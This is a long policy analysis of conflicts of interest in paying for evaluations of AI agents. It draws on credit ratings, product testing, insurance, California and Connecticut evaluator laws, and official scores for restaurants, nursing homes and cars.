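*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's bond ratings with Moody's. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or the bond was of lower quality.

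Higher ratings may be more accurate if the earlier ones were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. It interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information.

Both explanations may be partly right. An issuer that hires an agency may show it confidential plans, which could justify a higher rating. The link with large fees looks more like capture, although large issuers might also have more useful information to share. The historical evidence doesn't show how much the new customer influenced S&P's judgement.

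### The case for letting the rated party pay

When the rated party pays for a rating, everyone else can read it for free. Suppose an evaluation of a purchasing agent costs $200,000 and would save each of 1,000 small companies $500. Together they would save $500,000, but none of them would buy the evaluation alone, and each would prefer that somebody else did. The agent's developer can pay once and publish the rating for all of them. It can also give the evaluator access to the harness and the logs, which a buyer may not be able to do.

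Defenders of issuer payment also argue that a rater that misleads its readers will lose its reputation and eventually have nothing to sell. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical study, argues that reputation can keep ratings sound whoever pays, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more to distort them than issuer payment did. In its model, agencies produce too little information when investors pay, while issuer payment is efficient if issuers have to disclose what the agency finds.

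Andersen eventually lost its reputation and its clients, and it stopped auditing in 2002. But by then Enron's shareholders had already lost their money, and for some partners, losing Enron as a client had been a more immediate worry than Andersen's reputation. Reputation may work better as a check for a purchasing agent that makes thousands of payments a month, because customers soon discover how often it fails, but it will work poorly for disasters that happen once a decade.

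Ratings paid for by investors can also be biased. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants tended to skew their ratings to suit their clients' investments. Scrutiny by sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. Similarly, a company that had already bought an agent might welcome a rating that justified the purchase.

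### Product testing

Electrical safety testing is a well-known case of manufacturers choosing and paying their private raters. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who paid for losses when wiring caught fire. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money. UL's testing business is now a listed company, UL Solutions, while a separate nonprofit writes the standards.

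The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an approved laboratory to certify many kinds of workplace equipment. Since 1988 several laboratories have been able to compete for this business. OSHA approves each one for particular test standards, requires it to be independent of the manufacturers and checks its work. The laboratories must also inspect factories, so that a manufacturer can't submit one good sample and then sell a cheaper version.

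A manufacturer could still look for a lenient laboratory, but the test standard may specify how hot a cable can get and how to measure it, which leaves the laboratory less to decide. Another laboratory can buy the same product and repeat the test. An AI evaluator that chooses its own measures has many more ways to please a client.

The European system for medical devices shows how a certifier can follow the procedure and miss a fraud. A manufacturer of higher-risk devices hires a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved to check such devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired Germany's TÜV Rheinland to check its quality controls for breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone.

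TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced every one in advance. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records during that time. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone.

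This may not have been capture, because PIP also deceived its inspector. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that the rules at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. But a body that depends on manufacturers for its income has little reason to search harder than the rules require. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to select runs without warning and compare them with bank records, instead of accepting a set the deployer prepared.

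### AIUC's three businesses

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines several of these roles. It writes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, accredits the auditors who check agents against it, and deals in insurance for agents. With the accountants' body AICPA, it now offers the combined controls audit and quarterly agent tests that Desai described.

Each role could influence the others. A standard that few agents can meet would lead to few certificates and perhaps few insurance customers. An accredited auditor that failed many agents might lose developers to another auditor on AIUC's list, and AIUC would have to decide how much that mattered. The AICPA's involvement helps somewhat, because its code bars accountants from charging audit clients a fee that depends on the result, but clients can still replace a strict accountant with a more lenient one.

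Insurance could counter the pressure on auditors to be lenient. Suppose auditors report that one in 1,000 of an agent's payments goes to a fraudster, when the true rate is two in 1,000, and each such payment costs $45,000. An insurer that trusted the report would expect claims to average $45 for every payment the agent makes, but they would actually average $90. The insurer would soon notice the difference and have good reason to demand stricter audits.

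This works only if whoever sets the standard loses money when claims are high. A company that earns a commission on policies while another insurer pays the claims may gain more from selling many policies than from rejecting risky agents. AIUC should therefore disclose how much of its income depends on claims.

Even an insurer that pays every claim has no direct financial reason to worry about harm the policy doesn't cover. If the agent leaked a supplier's private information and the policy excluded such leaks, a lenient privacy rating would cost the insurer nothing. Policies have limits, so a disaster far above the limit would cost the insurer no more than one that just reached it. An insurer that discovers a weakness may also raise the premium without telling other buyers.

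### Ways to separate the payer from the judge

California's SB 813 addresses money mainly by requiring IVOs to disclose changes in their funding. Any designation fee the state charges an IVO would pay for supervision, not evaluations. Because engaging an IVO remains voluntary, a developer could still choose and pay its own.

Stronger remedies act on different channels:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves open |
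|---|---|---|
| Limits on side services | A lenient evaluator can't win consulting work from the same client | The main fee and the hope of being rehired |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff can't move directly between evaluator and developer | The evaluator's own income |
| Pooled levy | A developer can't withhold payment after a bad rating | Who chooses the evaluator |
| Random assignment | A lenient reputation wins no clients | Laziness, bribes and poor matches |
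| Payment by buyers | The evaluator's client has more reason to want warnings | Buyers who wait for others to pay |
| Payment by insurers | The payer may lose money if the rating is too generous | Harm that the policy does not cover |

Kalkar and colleagues describe the most detailed levy. A law would require AI companies to pay sliding-scale fees into a common fund in advance. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the fund's administrator, which would select and pay an IVO for each evaluation. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among those with adequate expertise, methods and security. A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.

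The IVO would receive its money at agreed stages, such as when it delivered its evidence, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Several of the proposal's authors belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, but the plan would stop evaluators from voting on awards.

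The main precedents for a levy show that it is practical, but not that it makes evaluators honest. US public companies pay fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, but the FDA is a public agency, and companies can't take their applications to a rival.

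The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help finance them and assign them to developers. Developers would opt in to paying its fee, which would make the plan easier to start but let those with the most to hide stay out. Congress could reduce that problem by making participation a condition of selling agents to the government.

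A fund could also start without a law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run one, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The plan includes a list of approved evaluation methods that could change as AI does. Such a list would help keep out poor work, but a short one would also limit the variety of judgements that competing evaluators are supposed to provide.

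Cooling-off periods are easier to adopt, though they do less. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, recommends them for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. It also calls for work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Under Sarbanes-Oxley's narrow cooling-off rule, a firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. A long ban would shrink an already small field, and a year away from frontier models can make an expert's knowledge out of date. Letting people evaluate any developer except their recent employer would keep more of them at work.

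Remedies that control assignment give power to the fund administrator. Evaluators would need to please the administrator instead of developers, and if it disliked unusual methods, they would learn to avoid them. Random assignment among all qualified evaluators limits this influence better than bidding does, but it may send an expert in coding agents to examine a payments agent. Drawing at random from evaluators with the relevant expertise would be a sensible compromise, if there are enough of them.

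For agents that could seriously harm outsiders, a levy, random assignment and back-checks together seem worth their cost. For an ordinary purchasing agent, a cheaper arrangement might be enough. Developers could hire whichever evaluator they liked, and a small levy would pay for assigned evaluators to re-rate a random sample of agents using the same logs. If an evaluator's ratings for paying developers averaged eight points higher than the second ratings, buyers would know roughly how much to subtract, even if they didn't know whether shopping or capture caused the gap.

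## What happens when law relies on private ratings

Legal protection, like payment, can be a reason to want a lenient rating. Suppose a new law required courts to dismiss any claim over a bad payment if the purchasing agent that made it held a grade of B or better. The agent's developer would then want a B even if no customer ever read the rating. Customers would also want an agent with a B if the law protected them too. A customer who pays for legal protection, unlike one who pays for information, has no reason to avoid a careless evaluator.

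### How ratings became part of financial law

In the 1930s US regulators told banks to buy only bonds that the main agencies rated "investment grade", meaning fairly unlikely to default. According to Demos, a US policy organisation, such a rating later became a kind of licence to sell or hold certain securities.

In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its capital rule for brokers, requiring them to hold less capital against highly rated securities. To stop a new agency from selling top grades, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs). Its staff initially recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

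According to the magazine Regulation (2007), bank and insurance regulators then adopted the label, and in the early 1990s the SEC used it again in safety standards for money market funds. The label also became a significant barrier to entry, because an agency without it could not offer issuers the same legal benefits. By the end of 2000, mergers had left only three recognised agencies.

A 2001 US rule required banks to hold $1.6 million of capital against $100 million of AAA securities backed by a pool of loans, and $8 million against the same amount of BBB securities. If both paid the same interest, a bank had a reason to prefer the AAA securities even when its own analysts thought the two equally risky.

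Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, argues that bond rating agencies had come to sell "regulatory licences", meaning access to the benefits that legal rules attach to a rating. An agency could then lose investors' trust and still keep its customers, as long as regulators accepted its ratings.

Rules that rely on ratings can't fully explain the demand for them, since Moody's was selling bond ratings in 1909, before any such rule existed. Reformers also disagree about how much damage the rules did. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, divides them into those who blame inflated ratings on payment by issuers and those who blame the licensing power that regulation gave the agencies. Coffee sides with the first group.

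Both explanations can be right. An agency paid by issuers has a reason to please them, and issuers will pay more for a rating that brings a legal benefit. But the legal benefit also weakens the case for making buyers pay for ratings, because a bank that wants to hold less capital may prefer a generous agency too.

### When the legal benefit outweighs the information

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency whose ratings inform investors and also determine how regulators treat them. In this model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the number of those securities, but can make ratings more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency inflates its ratings, and investors can no longer rely on it to gather information.

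A simpler example with invented figures shows how this can happen. An evaluator has 100 AI agents to assess, of which 60 are sound. Assessing an agent carefully costs $50,000. Developers will pay $300,000 for a certificate that customers believe, plus whatever its legal benefits are worth to them.

| Evaluator's approach | Income without a legal benefit | Income if each certificate is worth B in law |
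|---|---|---|
| Assess all 100 and certify the 60 sound ones | 60 × $300,000 − 100 × $50,000 = $13 million | $13 million + 60B |
| Certify all 100 without looking | Nothing, because customers ignore the certificates | 100B |

Without a legal benefit, careful work is more profitable than certifying everyone. This reverses when 40B exceeds $13 million, or when B exceeds $325,000. If the agents were more complicated and careful work cost $100,000 per agent, the threshold would fall to $200,000.

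In this example, developers buy the careless evaluator's certificates because they still count under the law, even though customers know the certificates mean nothing. The example leaves out the risk that a regulator will stop recognising the evaluator, and including that risk would raise the threshold.

### How far section 939A went

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to end federal agencies' reliance on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the agencies a year to review their rules for references to ratings, and then required them to replace those references with other standards of creditworthiness.

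The agencies largely complied, though some took much longer than others:

- In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, redefined "investment grade" to mean that a borrower has adequate capacity to repay. Banks now have to judge this for themselves and can't rely on a rating alone.
- In 2013 bank regulators adopted capital rules that replaced ratings of loan-backed securities with other methods, including a formula based on the quality of the loans and on which investors bear losses first.
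- The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and from its main rule for money market funds in 2015. It did not remove them from Regulation M, which limits trading by firms involved in selling new securities, until 2023.

These substitutes have faults too. A bank that judges its own bonds has a reason to be generous, and a formula can miss differences that a good analyst would notice.

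Section 939A also left a good deal of reliance on ratings in place. It applies to federal agencies, but states regulate insurance. Many private contracts and investment funds still require certain ratings. Even the Federal Reserve used the main agencies' ratings in 2020 to decide which companies qualified for its emergency bond-buying programmes.

### Why regulators keep using ratings

The Federal Reserve's choice illustrates the best argument for relying on private ratings. It needed to sort many companies within weeks, and the agencies had already rated them. A regulator of AI agents would face the same problem with more products, fewer experts, and products that change faster.

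A legal benefit can also create demand for evaluations that few customers would otherwise pay for. Fathom welcomed Connecticut's pilot scheme for IVOs partly because it gives companies an incentive to volunteer by offering them help in lawsuits.

A legal benefit large enough to create strong demand for evaluations may also make the resulting certificates uninformative. Insurers that cover agents' mistakes already have reason to pay for accurate evaluations, so lawmakers should not assume that nobody would buy them without that benefit.

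Regulators can also choose and hire the evaluators. After the 2008 financial crisis, US insurance regulators stopped relying on agencies' ratings for many mortgage securities and hired two investment firms, PIMCO and later BlackRock, to estimate the losses. This let regulators use private expertise without letting the seller choose the expert, although large investment firms may have their own interests in the market.

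### Private ratings at insurance companies

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, sorts the bonds that insurers own into risk categories. Insurers must hold more capital for bonds in riskier categories. If a recognised agency has rated a bond, the NAIC usually converts the rating into a category without doing its own analysis. It does this even for many private ratings, which only the borrower and a limited group of investors can see.

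Private ratings have become more important as insurers have bought more private credit, meaning loans that investment firms arrange outside the public bond market. US insurers held fewer than 3,000 privately rated securities in 2019 and more than 8,000 in 2023.

The NAIC's analysts compared their own assessments with private ratings for just over 100 securities. The private ratings averaged almost three notches higher, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The gap was larger for smaller agencies. The rating agency KBRA disputed the comparison, and the NAIC later took the report off its website.

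The comparison is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the private ratings were inflated. The sample was small, and the NAIC's analysts could have been too strict, especially if an agency had more information about the borrower.

Later losses are a better test of private ratings. *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities* (Segram, 2026) cites research from Columbia Business School suggesting that privately rated bonds become impaired twice as often as public bonds with the same grade. Colm Kelleher, chair of the bank UBS, has accused the insurance industry of "ratings arbitrage", or seeking favourable ratings to reduce capital requirements. The full losses may not be known for years, since private credit has not yet been through a long recession.

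The NAIC still lets insurers use private ratings, but since January 2026 its analysts have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more. The insurer can respond before the analysts override the rating. If an agency's rating is far too generous, its clients may therefore lose the benefit of that rating.

The European Union has stricter rules. Investors there can't use a fully private rating to meet regulatory requirements, and its recipient may share it with at most 150 people. But agencies have begun selling "restricted subscription" ratings to selected investors with an economic interest in the borrower, and investors can use these for regulatory purposes. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, questioned this practice in its *Call for Evidence On the restricted subscription and private credit ratings* (2026). It asked about cherry-picking and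 how often issuers seek such ratings from several agencies, but it had not yet concluded that there was abuse.

The general EU principle is that a rating with regulatory effect should be available to the public or to any subscriber. AI law should adopt a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could shop for a confidential assessment and reveal it only when a customer sued.

### What a favourable AI assessment earns

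The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered far more legal protection than the version that became law. Private organisations designated by the state attorney general would have certified AI developers. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, certification would have given developers an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct. A defendant who establishes an affirmative defence can win even if the claimant's case is otherwise sound.

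Lawmakers removed that defence. Under the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. This probably adds little to ordinary US negligence law, in which following an accepted standard is usually evidence of care but doesn't settle the matter.

The change greatly reduces the value of a lenient evaluator. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of facing a $20 million injury claim, which it would lose half the time. Its expected cost is $500,000 a year. The 2025 defence would have removed nearly all of that cost, whether the certifier was strict or lenient. This saving is well above the $325,000 at which the evaluator in the earlier example earns more by certifying everyone.

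Under the enacted wording, a jury can decide how much weight to give the audit. Suppose a rigorous audit reduces the developer's chance of losing from 50% to 40%, while a lenient one reduces it only to 48% because the claimant's lawyer shows the jury what the auditor skipped. The rigorous audit then saves the developer $100,000 a year on average, and the lenient one saves $20,000.

This works best if the claimant's lawyer can obtain the agent's log and compare it with the verdict. An evaluator who gave the purchasing agent a high grade would have to explain the ignored review flags.

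The enacted clause refers to the fact that someone performed an audit, whatever the result, and does not limit which side can use it. As a side effect, an injured person might use a critical audit against the developer that commissioned it. Some developers may respond by choosing auditors who ask fewer questions, or by hiring none.

Connecticut's pilot scheme also treats a verification as evidence rather than a defence. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets courts admit a verification only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for harms that the state approved the IVO to assess. A company can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

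Each IVO in the scheme proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, which the state must approve. An IVO could therefore try to attract clients with a looser definition. But the state can revoke its approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious fault in the IVO's methods.

| Measure | Legal value of a favourable assessment | Likely demand for lenient evaluators |
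|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 version | Defence against many injury and property claims | Strong, since any valid certificate would have offered the same defence |
| SB 813, as enacted | Evidence that a court weighs | Weak, if the claimant can examine the audit |
| Connecticut's pilot | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Weak to moderate, depending on the risk levels that the state approves |
| Great American AI Act draft | Helps the developer show regulators that it complies; no immunity for the developer | Moderate, since developers must hire an IVO and can choose which |

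The $45,000 invoice would probably fall outside both the 2025 Californian defence and Connecticut's scheme, because the company lost money but nobody was hurt and no property was damaged in the usual legal sense. California's enacted clause covers "harm" more broadly, so an audit could matter there.

Any legal benefit should also end when the assessment no longer describes the product. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. Connecticut requires IVOs to have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change.

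### When the evaluator is immune

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would protect the evaluator instead of the developer. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had audited, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. In that case, the victims or their representatives could sue.

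That exception is very narrow. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had met its legal duties and followed the regulator's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law on emergency medical products, and one clause still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person.

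The exception would not cover property losses. If an IVO deliberately approved a dangerous model and the model then caused $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the victims could not sue the IVO.

The regulator would still have to revoke the IVO's licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence or if the models it verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The lead auditor would also have to sign a statement that the report was accurate and left out nothing important. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence that requiring such signatures improved results in financial auditing. But the system would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so an IVO near the end of that period might have little future business to protect.

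A serious argument supports giving IVOs some protection from lawsuits. Suppose an IVO charges $200,000 for an audit and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion judgment. Its expected cost from lawsuits is $1 million, five times its fee. Small evaluators would probably leave the market, and the remaining ones might refuse to examine the most dangerous models.

Credit rating agencies reacted in much this way in July 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act had removed an exemption that protected them from liability as experts when companies quoted their ratings in a prospectus. The main agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for many loan-backed securities to disclose ratings, so new public deals stalled. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not enforce the requirement, and later extended this relief indefinitely.

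Liability can also make raters more cautious without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank, which increased rating agencies' exposure to lawsuits and penalties. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might likewise fail good agents, or fill its report with so many warnings that customers couldn't tell which mattered.

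A better rule would hold evaluators liable for gross negligence, meaning a serious failure of care, and cap the damages. The EU already lets investors and issuers sue credit rating agencies that break certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence. An evaluator of AI agents might be liable if it ignored clear entries in the log, but not if it made a reasonable judgement that later proved wrong. A common log would help courts distinguish the two cases.

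The cap would need to be high enough to deter dishonest ratings. In the earlier example of capture, an honest bad rating cost the evaluator $500,000 in expected future business. If the cap were ten times a $200,000 fee, or $2 million, honesty would be more profitable only if the evaluator faced more than a 25% chance of paying the full amount. Victims rarely sue and win that often, so regulators would also have to check evaluators' work.

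## How a single regulator score works and fails

If regulators have to check evaluators' work anyway, they could score AI agents themselves. None of the government AI programmes described below publishes such a score, so the evidence comes mostly from scores for restaurants, nursing homes and cars.

### The case for an official score

An official score would put all agents on one scale and stop developers from shopping among evaluators or threatening to take next year's contract to a rival evaluator. The agency could also rate every purchasing agent, including those whose developers would never volunteer.

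The agency could also have legal power to obtain evidence. Los Angeles County had more than 22,000 restaurants at the end of 1998, and health inspectors visited each one about twice a year at random times, according to *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003). The inspectors could close a kitchen if it was bad enough. With similar powers, an agency could choose which of an agent's runs to examine and compare them with bank records without needing the deployer's consent.

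Officials also have to answer to the public. In 2006 and 2007, a grand jury in San Diego County investigated why so many restaurants there had an A grade. A private evaluator's clients would probably not ask for an investigation into why their own ratings were so high.

### Five decisions behind one score

Anyone who designs an official score has to decide what to measure, how much each measure counts, where to set the cutoffs between grades, who collects the data, and when to change the method.

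| Decision | Los Angeles restaurant grades | US nursing-home stars | A score for purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Violations such as unsafe food temperatures | Inspections, staffing and quality of care | Money lost to fraud, flags ignored, or both? |
| Weights | 5 points off for a temperature violation, 3 for cockroaches | Staffing and quality can each add or remove a star | How much fraud would offset a fast, cheap service? |
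| Cut-offs | 90 points for an A | Inspection stars depend on rank within the state | A fixed pass mark or a ranking? |
| Data | County inspectors | State inspectors and the homes themselves | Official tests, logs of real work, or both? |
| Revision | New criteria in 1997 and 1998 | New staffing measures in 2018 and 2022 | Would old agents need new scores? |

The weights alone can decide which product wins. Suppose one purchasing agent scores 90 for avoiding fraud and 60 for completing tasks, while another scores 70 and 84. With equal weights, the second agent wins 77 to 75. If fraud counts for 70% of the total, the first wins 81 to about 74. A bank and a small shop might reasonably want different weights, but an official score uses the same weights for both.

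Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied the Los Angeles grades, made a similar point about health insurers in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005). Some people want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price, so a standard rating would not mean the same thing to both groups.

Officials also disagree about weights and cut-offs. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found that one serious violation could cost a restaurant up to 9 points in Georgia but no more than 4 in San Diego, although both used a 100-point scale. In Louisville, a score of 85 earned an A and 84 earned a C.

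### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Two months later the county's inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with its grade. By the end of 1998 most cities in the county required restaurants to display the card.

Diners paid attention to the grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Jin and Leslie estimate that compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. Revenue rose by 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

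Hygiene scores also rose, by 4.4 points or 5.3%. Kitchens could have become cleaner, or inspectors could have graded more leniently, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They estimated that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20%. The result became a standard argument for simple public grades.

The finding that Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

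The cards may still have improved health. An earlier version of the reanalysis, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), explains that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Admissions therefore vary so much that a sound statistical test could miss even a large improvement. But without the health result, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

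Revising the scoring method can also distort a score, as happened in Los Angeles. Until July 1997, inspectors could deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant. Dropping this deduction raised scores by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect of the grade cards, although the kitchens presumably had not changed. If an agency revised its score for AI agents, buyers could easily mistake a change in the method for a better product. The agency should state which version of the method it used for each score, and rescore some older agents under the new version.

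### San Diego's A grades

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. When Ho examined the county's records in November 2011, 99.9% of its 8,941 graded restaurants had an A. Eight had a B and none had a C. An A required 90 points. Of the restaurants with scores, 703 had exactly 90 and only two had 89.

Some of this may be harmless, since a restaurant that wants an A will try to reach 90. Restaurants could also pay $142 an hour for a second inspection. Of the 62 graded restaurants that had ever scored below 90, nearly a quarter had an A within a day. But too few restaurants paid for second inspections to explain the gap between 89 and 90.

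Inspectors' discretion is a more likely explanation. An inspector could often choose which violation to cite and whether to deduct two points or four for a dirty surface. One inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but added, "I usually warn somebody at that point."

San Diego's restaurant grades were inflated even though restaurants could not shop for a lenient inspector, so an official monopoly does not prevent inflated grades. An inspector who gives a B has to deal with an angry owner, who may complain to a politician, while nobody complains about an undeserved A. Officials can also inflate grades openly by lowering the cut-off. Louisville lowered the score needed for an A from 93 to 90 in January 2011, and to 85 that September.

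New York City's grades varied more, but Ho found that a good score was a poor predictor of how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections. Grading also took inspectors away from more dangerous restaurants to settle disputes over grades, and it did not noticeably reduce food-borne illness. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, however, finds that New York's restaurants complied better with food safety rules after grading began. Compliance could have improved without noticeably reducing illness if the rules that inspectors check are only weakly related to illness.

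Public records made it possible to discover San Diego's grade inflation. Ho downloaded 37,040 inspection reports from the county's website. If the county had published only letter grades, outsiders would have seen thousands of A's but could not have known how many restaurants had scored exactly 90.

### Self-reported stars for nursing homes

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has given nursing homes one to five stars since 2008. The rating starts from state inspectors' findings. In each state, the best 10% of homes get five stars for inspections and the worst 20% get one. This ranking prevents the kind of inflation seen in San Diego, but a five-star home may still be poor if the other homes in its state are worse.

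The ratings for staffing and quality of care can then each add or remove a star. Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016) gives the example of a home with three stars for inspections, two for quality and one for staffing. It loses a star for staffing and ends up with two overall. When its quality rating falls to one, it loses another.

At that time, the homes supplied the data for both adjustments. Brookings points out that an average home, with three stars from inspectors, could reach five through its own reports. Homes reported staffing on a form that covered only the two weeks before an inspection, so it did not show how many nurses came to work during the rest of the year.

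The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required nursing homes to submit payroll-based staffing data. Medicare began collecting the data in 2016 and using it in its star ratings in April 2018. VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that researchers found large day-to-day swings in staffing, low staffing at weekends, and many days when staffing was well below the level Medicare expected.

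The new data also changed the ratings. Kaiser Health News reported that in July 2018 Medicare gave its lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, or about 9%. These homes had gone many days without a registered nurse, had supplied data that Medicare could not verify, or had supplied none. About half of them also lost stars in their overall rating. The trade association LeadingAge New York confirms in *LeadingAge NY, LeadingAge Address Concerns About Nursing Home Staffing Data* that many homes showed lower staffing than under the old system.

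Even with payroll data, consumers could not see days of low staffing in the stars, which used average staffing over three months. A home with many nurses on weekdays and too few on Sundays could still look good. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that 7% of homes reported at least 30 days in 2018 with staffing below a legal requirement, and another 7% reported between 16 and 29 such days.

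In July 2022, Medicare added weekend staffing and staff turnover to its nursing home ratings. According to AHCA/NCAL (2022), which represents nursing homes, staffing ratings fell at 32% of homes and overall ratings fell at 25%, partly because Medicare also changed how it calculated the overall rating. The lower overall ratings probably did not mean that care had worsened at a quarter of the country's homes that month.

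The homes still submit the payroll data themselves, but an auditor can check it against what they paid their staff. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also gives homes the lowest possible score for turnover if they fail to submit staffing data or submit erroneous data. An agency that scored AI agents could treat missing logs the same way, so a deployer would gain nothing by withholding its worst runs.

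Here the judge stayed the same, and the ratings changed because the evidence improved. An official score for AI agents would therefore need a good evidence standard as much as private ratings would.

### Two sets of crash tests

American car buyers can consult an official rating and a private one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, gives cars up to five stars, and the rating must appear on new cars' window stickers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, runs its own tests and rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

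In NHTSA's main frontal test, the whole front of the car hits a wall at 35 miles per hour. Many real crashes are small-overlap crashes, which involve only one front corner, such as when a car hits a tree or clips an oncoming vehicle. The impact can then miss the main structures that absorb energy. In 2009 IIHS studied cars with good ratings in its own frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of these cars were small-overlap crashes.

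IIHS introduced a small overlap frontal crash test in 2012, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The driver's door came off a Volkswagen CC. NHTSA's frontal test could not have exposed these weaknesses because it spreads the force across the whole front of the car.

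Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, though some did so mainly on the driver's side, which IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year.

NHTSA has moved more slowly. In December 2015 it proposed adding an angled frontal crash to its ratings, but its next major revision, in November 2024, left that test out. A public agency has to publish its proposals, consider objections and justify the costs it imposes on industry, which gives people a say in the method but takes time.

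The car case supports combining an official minimum with private tests. Every new car must meet federal safety standards, and private testers can look for dangers beyond those standards without waiting for a new rule. If a private tester such as IIHS makes a mistake, new cars must still meet the federal standards.

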